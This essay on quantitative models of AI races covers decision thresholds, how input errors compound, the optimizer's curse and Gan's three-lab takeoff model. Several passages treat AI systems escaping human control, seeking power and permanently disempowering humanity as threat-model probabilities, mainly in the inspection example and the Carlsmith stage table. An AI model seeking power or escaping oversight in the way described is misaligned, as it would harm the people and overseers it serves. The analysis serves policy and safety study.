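This happens because s also sets how much speed racing adds, so at a 30% risk, pausing while a rival races means almost certain defeat. To separate the two effects, the last row of the table also doubles σ, which keeps the lone racer's chance at 82%. The unilateral threshold then falls to 3.1. So even the direction of the effect depends on a simplifying assumption in the paper.

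### Is the perceived cost rising?

The paper also argues that governments may be getting closer to the thresholds because they see loss of control as increasingly harmful. Its evidence includes a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatories, a statement on extinction risk signed by the heads of leading AI companies, two polls from 2023, and official measures such as the Bletchley Declaration and the creation of national AI safety institutes. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay about the paper from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, adds the 2026 International AI Safety Report to this evidence.

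A single poll can't show a rise in public concern about AI, and later polls don't clearly show one either. In 2023, 72% of American voters already wanted AI development to slow down (Vox, *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*), and 63% wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence (Vox, *AI that's smarter than humans?*). In 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*), but the questions differ too much for a proper comparison. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* gives better evidence of a rise. It reports that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up 7 points in two years, though they may have been thinking of their jobs.

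In the model, C is how bad a catastrophe would be and s determines how likely one is, so fear of a catastrophe can grow without C rising. Someone who has come to think that loss of control is more likely has lowered their estimate of s, which can raise the unilateral threshold. The surveys mostly measure concern, which mixes severity and likelihood.

Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of a related mistake in medicine. Doctors diagnose a recurrent blood clot by finding a new clot, which is also the outcome that treatment is supposed to prevent. A doctor who uses the classic formula would therefore count the clot twice, once in the probability and once in the harm.

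The public's fears also have to influence the government, and voters care about winning too. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but most also think the United States must develop AI faster than China. In the poll that the Los Angeles Times reported, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and just under half said the same of competing with China. President Trump nevertheless opposed slowing down because he feared China would gain an advantage.

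The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven acknowledges that the rise in perceived cost doesn't mean countries have crossed the threshold, and thinks that investment levels and competitive rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect more benefit than harm from racing. That may be true, but racing alone isn't good evidence for it. In the Trust world, a country with a C of 8 will race if it expects its rival to race. If two countries at parity are racing, we can therefore infer only that C is probably below 8.9, not that it is below 1.6, the level below which no amount of trust would persuade them to stop.

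### When a threshold is enough

People who disagree about how much racing helps can still use the cooperation threshold to settle a decision. At parity, a country that races while its rival pauses can at best raise its chance of victory from 50% to 100%, a gain of 0.5 if W is 1. But it also takes a 15% risk of getting −C instead of 1, an expected loss of 0.15 × (1 + C). The loss exceeds the gain whenever C is above 2.3, whatever the value of σ. A smaller winner's advantage strengthens the case for pausing.

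In terms of the standard gamble, C is above 2.3 for any government that would refuse a 30% risk of catastrophe to escape certain defeat. Two advisers who believe this of their government can agree that it should keep a mutual pause it trusts, even if one thinks racing gives a huge advantage and the other thinks it gives almost none. If they put the risk from racing at 5% instead of 15%, the threshold for C rises to 9, and the question becomes whether the government would refuse a 10% risk. Many people would be confident that it would, at least if the catastrophe were extinction.

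The unilateral threshold has no such limit, because it keeps rising as racing becomes more effective. If a lone racer has a 95% chance of winning, the threshold is 50. If it has a 99% chance, the threshold is about 277. Suppose two advisers agree that C is 20 and that the rival is certain to race. One thinks a lone racer would win 82% of the time and recommends pausing. The other thinks it would win 95% of the time and recommends racing. The threshold doesn't resolve their disagreement, but it shows that they disagree about how much speed helps rather than how bad a catastrophe would be. They may be able to find evidence about speed, for instance in how quickly other companies have caught up when a leading one delayed a model.

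They also have to agree about what the rival is doing. One reader of *The Selfish Moratorium* replied that China isn't really racing to superintelligence and mostly wants to spread cheap models through its industry. If the reader is right and China stays on that course, the United States should compare its C with the cooperation threshold instead of the unilateral one. At parity and with σ at 0.1, an American government with a C of 4 should then pause, but should race if China is racing.

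## How errors in many inputs combine

The thresholds in the last section moved a long way when a single input changed. Most race models have several doubtful inputs at once, and critics argue that this makes the results useless for decisions. The argument has four steps:

- Nobody knows the inputs well.
- When the model combines the inputs, their errors compound.
- The possible results then range so widely that they support opposite recommendations.
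- The modeller reports a single number, which hides the range.

Each step is true of some models and not others, as an example with numbers shows.

### Six uncertain factors

Suppose a government could pay $2 billion a year to have inspectors check every company in a race. It estimates the yearly benefit by multiplying six factors:

| Factor | Best guess |
|---|---|
| Powerful new systems each year | 10 |
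| Share that would try to escape human control | 10% |
| Chance that such a system succeeds | 5% |
| Chance that an escape causes a disaster | 10% |
| Loss from a disaster | $10,000 billion |
| Share of disasters that inspections would prevent | 10% |

The product is $5 billion, so the inspections seem worth their cost. But suppose the government can say with 90% confidence only that the true value of each factor lies between a third of its best guess and three times its best guess.

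If all six guesses were three times too high, the product would be 729 times too high. This is very unlikely if the errors are independent, because some guesses will be too high and others too low. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying becomes adding, and the spread of a sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. If each error follows a bell curve on that scale, the government knows the product to within a factor of

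3^√6 ≈ 15

The 90% range for the benefit therefore runs from about $0.3 billion to $74 billion. Errors compound much more slowly than in the worst case. Some inputs are also easier to determine than others. If the government could establish three of the six factors exactly, for instance by counting new systems, the remaining error would be a factor of about 7.

Values within the range lead to opposite recommendations, since the benefit has a 29% chance of being less than the $2 billion cost. That is a reason for doubt, but the government still has a 71% chance of gaining from the inspections, and it can lose at most $2 billion. If the inspections cost $200 million, the benefit would exceed the cost across the whole 90% range, so the factor of 15 wouldn't change the recommendation.

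A modeller can fix the problem of giving a single number by reporting the range. People who argue for inspections without a model rely on the same six guesses and usually give no range for any of them.

### Correlated errors and skewed results

The factor of 15 holds only if the errors are independent, and in AI forecasting they often aren't. Someone who underestimates how capable AI will be is likely to underestimate both its chance of escaping and the damage it could do. The table shows how well the government knows the product if every pair of errors has the same correlation.

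| Correlation between errors | The product could be wrong either way by a factor of |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 7 |
| 0 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 150 |
| 1 | 729 |

Even a weak positive correlation triples the error. Negative correlation reduces it, and could occur if a smaller share of new systems were dangerous in years with more new systems.

The range is also lopsided, because tripling the best guess adds more dollars than dividing it by three removes. With independent errors, the average benefit is therefore about $19 billion, nearly four times the $5 billion that comes from multiplying the best guesses. An expected-value calculation needs the average. The government could have found it by multiplying the factors' averages instead of their midpoints, but only because the errors are independent.

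About half of that $19 billion comes from the 5% of cases with the largest benefits. The government knows least about those cases, and the calculation can easily exaggerate them. For example, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale has no upper limit, so it lets some of the probabilities exceed 100%. The effect is negligible here, but it can become serious when the probabilities are high.

### When errors cancel

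A government choosing between two policies may not need to know how much either is worth. Suppose two inspection plans cost the same, and the first would prevent 10% of disasters and the second 15%. The other five factors are the same for both plans, so the second is worth 1.5 times as much as the first whether the benefits are in millions or trillions, and the factor of 15 doesn't affect the choice.

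Cancelling the five common factors still leaves the errors in the 10% and the 15%. If the government knows those two numbers only to within a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the second plan has about a 67% chance of being better. The government also can't tell from this comparison whether either plan is worth paying for, because the cost doesn't depend on the common factors, so they don't cancel when a plan's benefit is compared with its cost.

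An uncertain input can also affect the value of both options without cancelling out. In the first example, a company could release its system at a 10% risk of disaster or wait and face a 1% risk. If the loss from a disaster is L, releasing is worth 9 − 0.1L and waiting is worth 5.94 − 0.01L, so the company should wait if L is above 34 and release if it is below. L doesn't cancel because the company is ten times as likely to suffer the loss if it releases, and the gain from the market doesn't depend on L. A company that knew only that L was between 20 and 500 could not tell which option was better.

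### Three ways to test the inputs

The square-root rule works only for simple products. For other models, a modeller can use Monte Carlo simulation. The modeller chooses a probability distribution for each uncertain input, draws a random value from each, and calculates the result, then repeats the draws and the calculation thousands of times. The resulting distribution shows the average, the range and the share of cases in which a policy is worthwhile. The inputs can be correlated if the modeller specifies how.

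American agencies used this method to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Metcalf and Stock (2017) describe the procedure in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*. The agencies ran three combined models of the climate and economy under five scenarios for growth and emissions. For each pairing of model and scenario, they drew 10,000 values for how much the planet warms when greenhouse gases double. They repeated these 150,000 runs for three discount rates, the yearly rates at which a model reduces the value of future benefits. The results were skewed like those of the inspections, with an average above the median in every scenario.

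The agencies chose the discount rates instead of drawing them at random, and lowering the rate from 5% to 3% nearly quadrupled the estimated cost for 2020. A Monte Carlo range can seem to cover all the uncertainty even when it omits the most important input.

One-at-a-time sensitivity analysis is simpler. The modeller moves one input to the bottom and then the top of its range while holding the others at their best guesses, records the results, and repeats this for each input. This shows which single error could reverse a decision. Moving any one of the six inspection factors across its range changes the benefit from $1.7 billion to $15 billion, so an error in any one of them could push the benefit below the $2 billion cost.

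But this method never tries two errors together, so it misses the $0.3 billion and the $74 billion. It can also miss an input's importance completely. Suppose inspectors can detect cheating only if they have both access to data centres and equipment for examining the chips, and the modeller starts by assuming they have neither. Adding either one alone changes nothing, so the analysis would suggest that neither matters.

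Variance-based analysis deals with combinations. Variance is the average squared distance of the results from their mean, and the method divides it among the inputs. Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022), in *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, explain how. For an input x and a result y, the first-order effect is the share of the variance that x produces by itself:

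S = V(E(y | x)) / V(y)

Here E(y | x) is the average result for a given value of x, and V is the variance. The rest comes from interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. An input's total effect is its first-order effect plus all its interactions.

In the inspection example, each factor's first-order effect is about 4%, so learning one factor's true value would reduce the variance by only about 4% on average. The six first-order effects together account for 25% of the variance, and interactions account for the other 75%. Each factor's total effect is 39%, so all six matter. (The total effects add up to more than 100% because an interaction counts towards every factor involved in it.) If the government measured the spread in ratios instead of dollars, the interactions would disappear and each factor would account for a sixth of the variance.

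### Whether more detail helps

Modellers often respond to criticism by adding detail. Puy and colleagues studied whether added detail makes results more certain when there are no data to check the model against, as is the case with AI races. They counted how many inputs had a total effect above 5%, and how many inputs had to interact to explain 99% of the variance. They then generated more than two million artificial models and found that uncertainty tended to grow as inputs and interactions increased.

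Puy and colleagues saw the same pattern in real models. One simulates radioactive waste leaking from a repository into a surrounding buffer, then into rock and groundwater, and finally into people's drinking water. The number of influential inputs rises from one to two, then five, then six, and the result becomes more uncertain at every stage, with the biggest jump where the waste leaves the buffer. They conclude that regulators should limit the radioactivity leaving the buffer instead of the dose people receive, because the model can support the first number much better than the second. A race modeller could similarly stop at an earlier result, such as how many months a pause would take off the lead, instead of calculating the chance of human extinction.

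*Mind the hubris* (2022) gives a geometrical reason for the growth in uncertainty. Each added input adds a dimension to the space of possible values, and a larger share of that space then lies in the corners, where several inputs are extreme together. The largest circle that fits inside a square leaves out 21% of it, while the largest ball that fits inside a six-dimensional cube leaves out 92%. A very detailed model may also take so long to run that nobody can explore those corners, and its results then look more precise than they are.

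Adding detail to a model doesn't always make its results more uncertain. In the artificial models, extra inputs didn't necessarily widen the range of results if interactions between inputs were limited. A Covid model with vaccination added was about as uncertain as the basic version, while a third version, with several vaccination strategies, was generally the most uncertain.

Splitting one input into several can increase or reduce the error, depending on how well people know the parts. Suppose the government replaces one inspection factor, known to within a factor of three, with the product of two others. The error grows to a factor of 4.7 if it knows each of those to within a factor of three, but shrinks to a factor of 1.8 if it knows each to within a factor of 1.5. Using fewer inputs doesn't necessarily make a model more reliable, because leaving out an uncertain cause of disaster usually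 amounts to setting its probability to zero.

### The dispute over climate models

Economists argued at length about these problems before anyone built the AI race models of 2025 and 2026. In *Climate Change Policy*, the MIT economist Pindyck (2013) called the models behind the social cost of carbon "close to useless as tools for policy analysis". He said that arbitrary inputs had huge effects on the results, and that the models gave a false impression of precision.

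Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, cites two well-known estimates of the cost of emitting a ton of carbon dioxide: William Nordhaus's $11 and the more than $200 implied by Nicholas Stern's work. They used different models, but most of the gap came from the discount rate. Avoiding $100 of damage in 50 years is worth about $9 today at a discount rate of 5% a year, and $61 at 1%. Economists have no agreed way to choose between such rates, so a modeller who wants a particular result can pick the rate that produces it. Pindyck thinks the model is almost a distraction, because choosing the discount rate largely determines the answer.

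Pindyck doesn't think Monte Carlo simulation solves the problem, because nobody knows the right distributions to draw from. He tried three plausible distributions for future warming with the same mean and variance, but they gave very different values for how much society should pay to avoid it. He adds that modellers invented the equation linking temperature to economic damage, which is an error in the model's structure, not its parameters. In a passage quoted in *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018), he prefers a simple sensitivity analysis of the key parameters.

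Pindyck's alternative is to ask experts about a few catastrophic outcomes. In his example, 50 years from now there is a 20% chance of a 10% fall in GDP, a 10% chance of a 30% fall and a 5% chance of a 50% fall. The expected loss is 7.5% of GDP. Discounted to today, that is 4.6% at a rate of 1% and 0.65% at a rate of 5%. Pindyck accepts that this simpler method leaves the dispute about discounting as large as before, but it makes the dispute obvious.

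Metcalf and Stock reply that governments have to act, and that leaving out a number is also a choice. In 2006 the American highway safety agency set fuel standards without counting any benefit from lower carbon emissions, because estimates of that benefit varied so much. A court rejected this in 2008, ruling that the value was "certainly not zero". The agency's next proposal used $7 a ton, the average of $14 and zero, so requiring a number doesn't guarantee a good one. In an earlier version of their paper, Metcalf and Stock (2015) compared the models with five alternatives, including a panel of experts, and found that each alternative failed several tests, such as whether it shows researchers which questions would be most useful to study.

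A government deciding about an AI race is in the same position as the highway agency. If it leaves loss of control out of its calculation because nobody can estimate the probability, it treats the probability as zero. Metcalf and Stock's other main argument is weaker for AI. They expect research to narrow the range of climate damage estimates over time, partly because the early effects of warming are producing new data. Modellers may learn something from smaller AI accidents, but these are a poor guide to a catastrophe that has never happened.

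Pindyck thinks the possibility of catastrophe can justify a strong policy even when a model can't supply a reliable price. According to a review from the Independent Institute, he argues in his later book *Climate Future* that countries should push hard to cut emissions.

### Choosing the highest estimate

Errors can do harm even when they average out to zero, because anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate will tend to overestimate its value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this problem and studied how large it can be.

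*Optimizer's curse*, an online encyclopaedia entry, reproduces their simplest case. Three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the decision-maker should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The disappointment shrinks if one option really is much better than the others. (In 2007 Smith and Winkler corrected some of their figures for such cases, but this pattern remained.)

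Their remedy is a Bayesian adjustment, which Smith and Winkler describe as "disciplined skepticism". The decision-maker first asks what options of this kind are usually worth, and then moves from that value towards the estimate, further if the estimate is reliable. If true values have a mean of m and a variance of τ², and the estimate has an error variance of σ², then

Adjusted value = m + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (estimate − m)

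When every option has the same m, τ² and σ², the adjustment lowers the highest estimates without changing their order. The decision-maker picks the same option but expects less from it. The order can change when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose plans of a certain kind are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. One plan has an estimated value of 10 with a standard error of 5, and another has an estimated value of 2 with a standard error of 0.5. Their adjusted values are 0.4 and 1.6, so the second plan is better. In a race model, an extreme strategy is likely to resemble the first plan, because there is less experience to judge it by.

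Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that people shouldn't take expected-value estimates literally even when the estimates are unbiased. He was mainly criticising claims, often based on rough guesses, that some charities do enormous good. If plans are again worth 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 1 with a standard error of 1 has an adjusted value of 0.5, while an estimate of 10 with a standard error of 10 has an adjusted value of only 0.1. So if the error grows in proportion to the estimate, a huge claimed benefit can be less persuasive than a modest one.

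Karnofsky's argument would greatly reduce the estimate for the inspections. Suppose safety programmes like this one typically produce about $2 billion in benefits, and 90% of them produce between $0.4 billion and $10 billion. Applying the formula on a logarithmic scale then cuts the average benefit from $19 billion to $3.6 billion. The inspections would still be worth doing at a cost of $2 billion, but no longer at $10 billion.

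The starting point is hard to choose because there have been no past races to superintelligence from which to learn what a pause or an inspection is usually worth. Someone who thinks ordinary safety programmes are a poor guide to AI will adjust the estimate much less. The bell curve in the formula also gives enormous effects almost no probability, although a few programmes, such as the eradication of smallpox, have had them. A distribution that gives extreme successes more probability reduces a large estimate by less. People should also be as sceptical about the benefits of winning as they are about the benefits of pausing.

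### Multiplying the steps to catastrophe

The catastrophe probability in a race model may be the product of several guesses. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides the path to an AI takeover by 2070 into six stages and estimates the probability of each, assuming that all the earlier stages have happened.

| Stage | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, plans ahead and understands its situation | 65% |
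| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a dangerous version that people still want to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of Carlsmith's probabilities is about 5%, an estimate he later raised to more than 10%. Small changes at each stage change the product a lot. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.8%. The estimate covers only AI that seeks power, so a modeller who wanted the total risk would have to add misuse, war and other causes.

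Since each probability is conditional on the earlier stages, the multiplication is valid whether or not the stages are independent. But critics doubt that people condition their guesses in this way, and Eliezer Yudkowsky calls failing to do so the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that he had to survive six stages with roughly even odds at each. But a candidate who has survived the first three is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his odds at the fourth should be higher. Likewise, in a world where AI has already done great damage by seeking power, people have probably failed to control it several times, which makes a complete takeover more likely.

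The result also depends on whether a model lists the steps to catastrophe or the steps to survival. Carlsmith lists things that must all happen for a catastrophe, so every added stage lowers the estimated risk. Someone could instead list six things that must all go right for humanity to survive. If each has a 90% chance, the chance of survival is 53% and the risk is 47%. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which rebuilds Carlsmith's argument with a probability distribution for each input, reports that researchers who discussed the model thought his structure leaned towards optimism. They wanted a balance between this structure and its reverse, which would lean towards pessimism. They also suggested giving evidence from outside the model as much weight as the model's result, much as Karnofsky would.

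Bates, another critic, thinks the usual estimates are too high. For *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates asked 42 people from online forums on AI risk and related subjects to give a probability for each stage in a similar list. In each of 5,000 simulations, Bates picked one person's answer at random for each stage and multiplied the answers together. The risk was below 3% in about half of the simulations and at least 50% in about 5%. Bates's headline estimate was 1.6%.

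Mixing people's answers assumes that their disagreements at different stages are unrelated. Suppose one expert gives 20% at all six stages and another gives 90%. Multiplying each expert's own answers gives 0.006% and 53%, which average 27%. If a simulation instead picks between the experts at random at every stage, the average is 0.55⁶, or 2.8%. Picking at random is reasonable if each expert is equally likely to be right about any given stage, but not if one of them has a better general understanding of AI. Bates replied that the survey answers were only modestly correlated. Even so, keeping each person's answers together gave an average risk of about 17%, compared with just under 10% after mixing.

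The rest of the fall to 1.6% comes from using the geometric mean of the odds, which very low values pull down sharply. Some forecasters use this average to combine opinions, but it isn't the right figure for an expected-utility calculation. If there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%, the chance of a catastrophe is 5.1%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.2%. If Bates's figures were estimates of a single release risk, a company with the 4.6% threshold from the first example would release if it used the 1.6% figure, but it should use the ordinary average of nearly 10% and wait.

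The spread of Bates's results is more useful than the headline figure. If the risk is probably either very low or very high, it is worth finding out which before deciding whether to race. Bates found that the low-risk and high-risk cases differed most in the answers about whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over, and recommended more research on that question.

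## A race model fitted to numbers, and its sensitivity

In a full race model, uncertain inputs also interact, because the rivals' speed and the danger depend on each other. Gan's model is a good case to study because the paper reports dozens of reruns with different inputs. In the model, three identical labs race through takeoff, the period that ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

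### Speed and danger

Each lab divides its computing power, or compute, among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Compute doubles every six months whatever the lab does. Capability, F, is 0 at the start of takeoff and 1 at the end, and it grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

K is the lab's total compute, x is the share it puts into capability research, and φ(F) is how productive research is when the lab has models of capability F. Because of the square root, quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress. Better models help with research, so the same compute produces progress ten times as fast at the end of takeoff as at the start.

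A lab that puts half its compute into capability research finishes in 18 months and covers the second half of the capability scale in the last three months. If it cuts the share to 25%, it finishes in 22.1 months. The delay is small because compute keeps growing, so a slower lab has more compute by the time it reaches each later stage.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. A lab that spends 5% of its compute on safety adds 0.086 to this stock each month. The hazard, which is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, is

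λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the danger of using a system of capability F for a month, and k(F) is the danger of moving up to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. Going slower adds months of exposure to the systems in use, but the lab also reaches each level with more safety knowledge. At a rate of 0.086 a month, that knowledge halves the danger at any given capability every eight months.

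Adding up the hazard over the whole takeoff gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75% corresponds to an H of 1.39. Catastrophe here means a loss of control over AI during takeoff, and Gan assumes that the danger ends when takeoff does.

### When a lab stops speeding up

If there is no catastrophe, every lab ends up with a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3B for commercial leadership. The chance that lab n wins the prize depends on when each lab finishes:

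p = e^(−κTₙ) / Σ e^(−κTₘ)

Tₙ is the month in which lab n finishes, and the sum covers all the labs. The contest sensitivity, κ, sets how much finishing early raises a lab's chance of winning. If κ is 0, each of the three labs has a 33% chance, whenever it finishes. At Gan's value of 0.075, a lab that finishes a year before each of its two rivals has a 55% chance. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three labs' businesses and the prize.

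Suppose all three labs are level and one of them considers finishing a month sooner. It would get its money earlier, which is worth 0.25% of its expected payoff at a discount rate of 3% a year. It would also have a better chance of the prize, which is worth another 2.5%. It must weigh this total gain of 2.75% against the extra danger.

Gan measures the danger by the "value of a month", V, which is how much the cumulative hazard would fall if takeoff lasted a month longer. Each lab is the source of a third of the industry's hazard, so a lab that speeds up alone adds only V/3. It therefore speeds up until V/3 is 2.75%, which makes V 8.25%. For N labs, a monthly discount rate of r, and a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's total value, the condition is

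V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three labs and a prize share of one half, this is 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%. In the baseline, V rises with the share of compute that the labs put into research, and it reaches 8.25% when that share is 50%.

The labs could instead adopt a common rule that sets one research share for all of them to maximise their joint payoff. Speeding up would no longer improve any lab's chance of the prize, because all three would finish together, and the joint payoff would include the hazard from all of them. The labs would therefore keep slowing down until V fell to r, or 0.25%. A racing lab accepts a month of delay only if it reduces the hazard by 33 times as much.

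### Targets, assumptions and fitted values

The model's main inputs fall into three groups.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| **Length of takeoff at full speed** | 18 months | AI Futures Project |
| **Catastrophe probability at full speed** | 75% | AI Futures Project |
| **Catastrophe probability under regulation** | 40% | AI Futures Project |
| **Number of labs** | 3 | AI Futures Project |
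| **Compute for research and for safety** | 50% and 5% | Assumed |
| **Time for compute to double** | 6 months | Assumed |
| **Share of hazard from systems in use** | 50% | Assumed |
| **Share of hazard in the second half of the capability scale** | 75% | Assumed |
| **Prize's share of industry value** | 50% | Assumed |
| **Discount rate** | 3% a year | Assumed |
| **Scale of the hazard** | Cumulative hazard of 1.39 at full speed | Fitted to the 75% |
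| **Safety knowledge gained** | 0.086 a month | Fitted to the 40% |
| **Contest sensitivity** | 0.075 a month | Fitted to the 50% research share |

To fit the rate of safety learning, Gan imagines that development stops for 12 months at the start of takeoff, while safety research continues, and then resumes at full speed. The fitted rate is 0.086 per month. At that rate, a year of learning multiplies all later hazard by 0.36, reducing it from 1.39 to 0.49. The danger during the pause adds about 0.02, and the total of 0.51 corresponds to a 40% probability of catastrophe.

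Gan sets the contest sensitivity, κ, after everything else. At a research share of 50%, a month of delay would save 8.3% of hazard. Impatience and the labs' disregard for two thirds of the hazard would justify racing only if a month saved no more than 0.75%, so Gan chooses the κ that makes up the difference. This value is not based on data about how customers reward an early lead. The calculation also determines only the product of κ and the prize, π, so a prize half as large with a contest twice as sensitive would fit equally well.

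Gan imposes the 50% research share, which isn't part of the AI Futures Project's worked example. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), has a "reference allocation" of 50% for research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers.

### What supports the targets

The targets come from a single paragraph about a proposed "safety-case" regime, in which outside assessors would estimate each company's risk and the government would cap it. The AI Futures Project imagines the assessors concluding that a full-speed takeoff would last 1.5 years and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that the regime could cut this chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. It says that with three companies, that would mean an average risk of roughly 1% a month. It doesn't derive the 75% or the 40%.

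The 75% does match what members of the group believe. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports a table by Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the group's plan for delaying superintelligence to 2040. Lifland puts the chance of avoiding a takeover in a near-full-speed race at 25%. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo says AI systems would more likely than not turn against people under current conditions. Gan also cites Ryan Greenblatt's 75% estimate for a takeoff with almost no safety effort, but Greenblatt also co-wrote the 2040 plan, so his estimate is hardly independent support.

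Lifland's table gives less support to the other targets. It puts the risk of takeover at 55% if the United States regulates its own companies, compared with 40% in the worked example. It also gives a takeoff of about a year for the race, but this is the time until AI could take over, which may come before AI surpasses all human experts. Lifland said he was "very much not confident" in the exact figures. According to Gan, the group's forecasting model has median takeoff lengths of 9 to 18 months, so 18 months is the slow end of the medians. The 90th percentiles run from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

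The 40% is the weakest target, because Gan applies it to a different policy from the one it was estimated for. The AI Futures Project expects a safety-case regime to work partly by slowing development late in takeoff, when the danger is greatest and AI can help most with safety research. It also expects the regime to encourage companies to withdraw misbehaving systems and choose safer designs. In the model, a year of ordinary safety research at the start achieves the whole reduction. Gan acknowledges that this is an assumption. If an early pause would achieve less than the full regime, the model overstates how quickly safety research reduces danger.

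The worked example doesn't include the length of the delay either. The 12 months match the AI Futures Project's separate estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. But three companies each running a 1% risk per month would reach a combined risk of 40% in about 17 months, which is shorter than the full-speed takeoff. If takeoff lasted 30 months, a combined risk of 40% would mean a risk of only about 0.6% per month for each company.

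Better evidence may be hard to find. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, another paper by Gan that uses the same takeoff model, says that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces hazard.

### Racing and the common rule

Two forces make labs in the model race faster than the common rule would allow. The labs compete for the prize, and each ignores two thirds of the hazard from its own speed. The table shows what happens when Gan removes one or both forces.

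| | Research share | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Racing, with both forces** | 50% | 75% |
| **Without the contest** | 0.33% | 12% |
| **Labs count all of their own hazard** | 3.1% | 33% |
| **Common rule, with neither force** | 0.06% | 6% |

Under the common rule, takeoff lasts 69 months instead of 18. By the end, the labs know so much more about safety that a system of the same capability is about 80 times less dangerous in use than it would be at the end of the race.

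If compute doubles every six months, it grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months. By the end, even 0.06% of a lab's compute is more than three times what a racing lab puts into research at the start. The 69-month estimate therefore depends on compute growing exponentially for almost six years, although labs would have much less reason to pay for that growth under a rule that kept the research share so low.

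The rule also leaves out foreign rivals. If the labs can finish at most 12 months late, the best common research share is 7.7%, takeoff lasts 30 months, and the catastrophe probability is 47%. So if China would catch up in about a year, an American rule could achieve only about 40% of the 69-point reduction.

In the abstract, Gan attributes most of the gap between racing and coordination to the contest. Removing the contest first cuts the catastrophe probability from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the gap. But if the labs first count all of their own hazard, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%.

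The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard will accept three times as much of it for any given gain, including a better chance of the prize. Neither figure is more correct. The 91% is the effect of ending the contest and changing nothing else, while the 39% is what ending the contest would add if a law had already made each lab pay for all the danger it creates.

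### A more or less intense race

Small changes to the contest have large effects on how much compute the labs put into research.

| | Research share | Length of takeoff | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Contest half as sensitive** | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| **Contest twice as sensitive** | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| **Two labs** | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
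| **Four or five labs** | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The share can't go above 95%, because safety research takes the other 5%. The share changes so much because V rises slowly with research. With two labs, they stop when V reaches 5.0%, and with three, they stop at 8.3%. Raising V from 5.0% to 8.3% requires more than quadrupling the research share. With four labs, the stopping point is 10.6%, which V never reaches.

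The catastrophe probability is less sensitive. Halving the contest sensitivity cuts the research share by five sixths but lengthens takeoff by only 63%. Still, someone who can't say whether a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning by 1.6 or by 6 can't choose between catastrophe probabilities of 49% and 81%. Under the common rule, takeoff lasts 69 months and the catastrophe probability is 6% in every row of this table, because nobody can gain on a rival.

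The effect of extra labs depends on whether each one is assumed to add to the total hazard. In the table, the industry's total hazard at a given research share is the same however many labs there are. Gan also tries a version in which every new lab adds its own hazard. Each lab may then put less into research as others join, but total risk still rises with each added lab, from one to five.

### Starting from a lower risk

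Gan repeats the analysis with a catastrophe probability of 25% at full speed, the figure the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for an AI takeover by 2100. Regulation reduces the cumulative hazard by the same proportion as before, so the target falls from 40% to 10%.

| | 75% at full speed | 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophe probability under the common rule** | 5.8% | 3.8% |
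| **Gap between racing and the common rule** | 69 points | 21 points |
| **Part of the gap that closes if the contest ends first** | 91% | 69% |
| **Part that closes if the contest ends last** | 39% | 20% |
| **Average of these two figures** | 65% | 44% |

The contest accounts for less in the second column because of how Gan fits it. The labs still race at a 50% research share, but a month of delay saves 1.7% of hazard instead of 8.3%, so a smaller prize incentive is enough to make them accept the danger. Putting 1.7% into the stopping condition gives a contest sensitivity of about 0.01, which means a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning by about 1.1 instead of 2.5.

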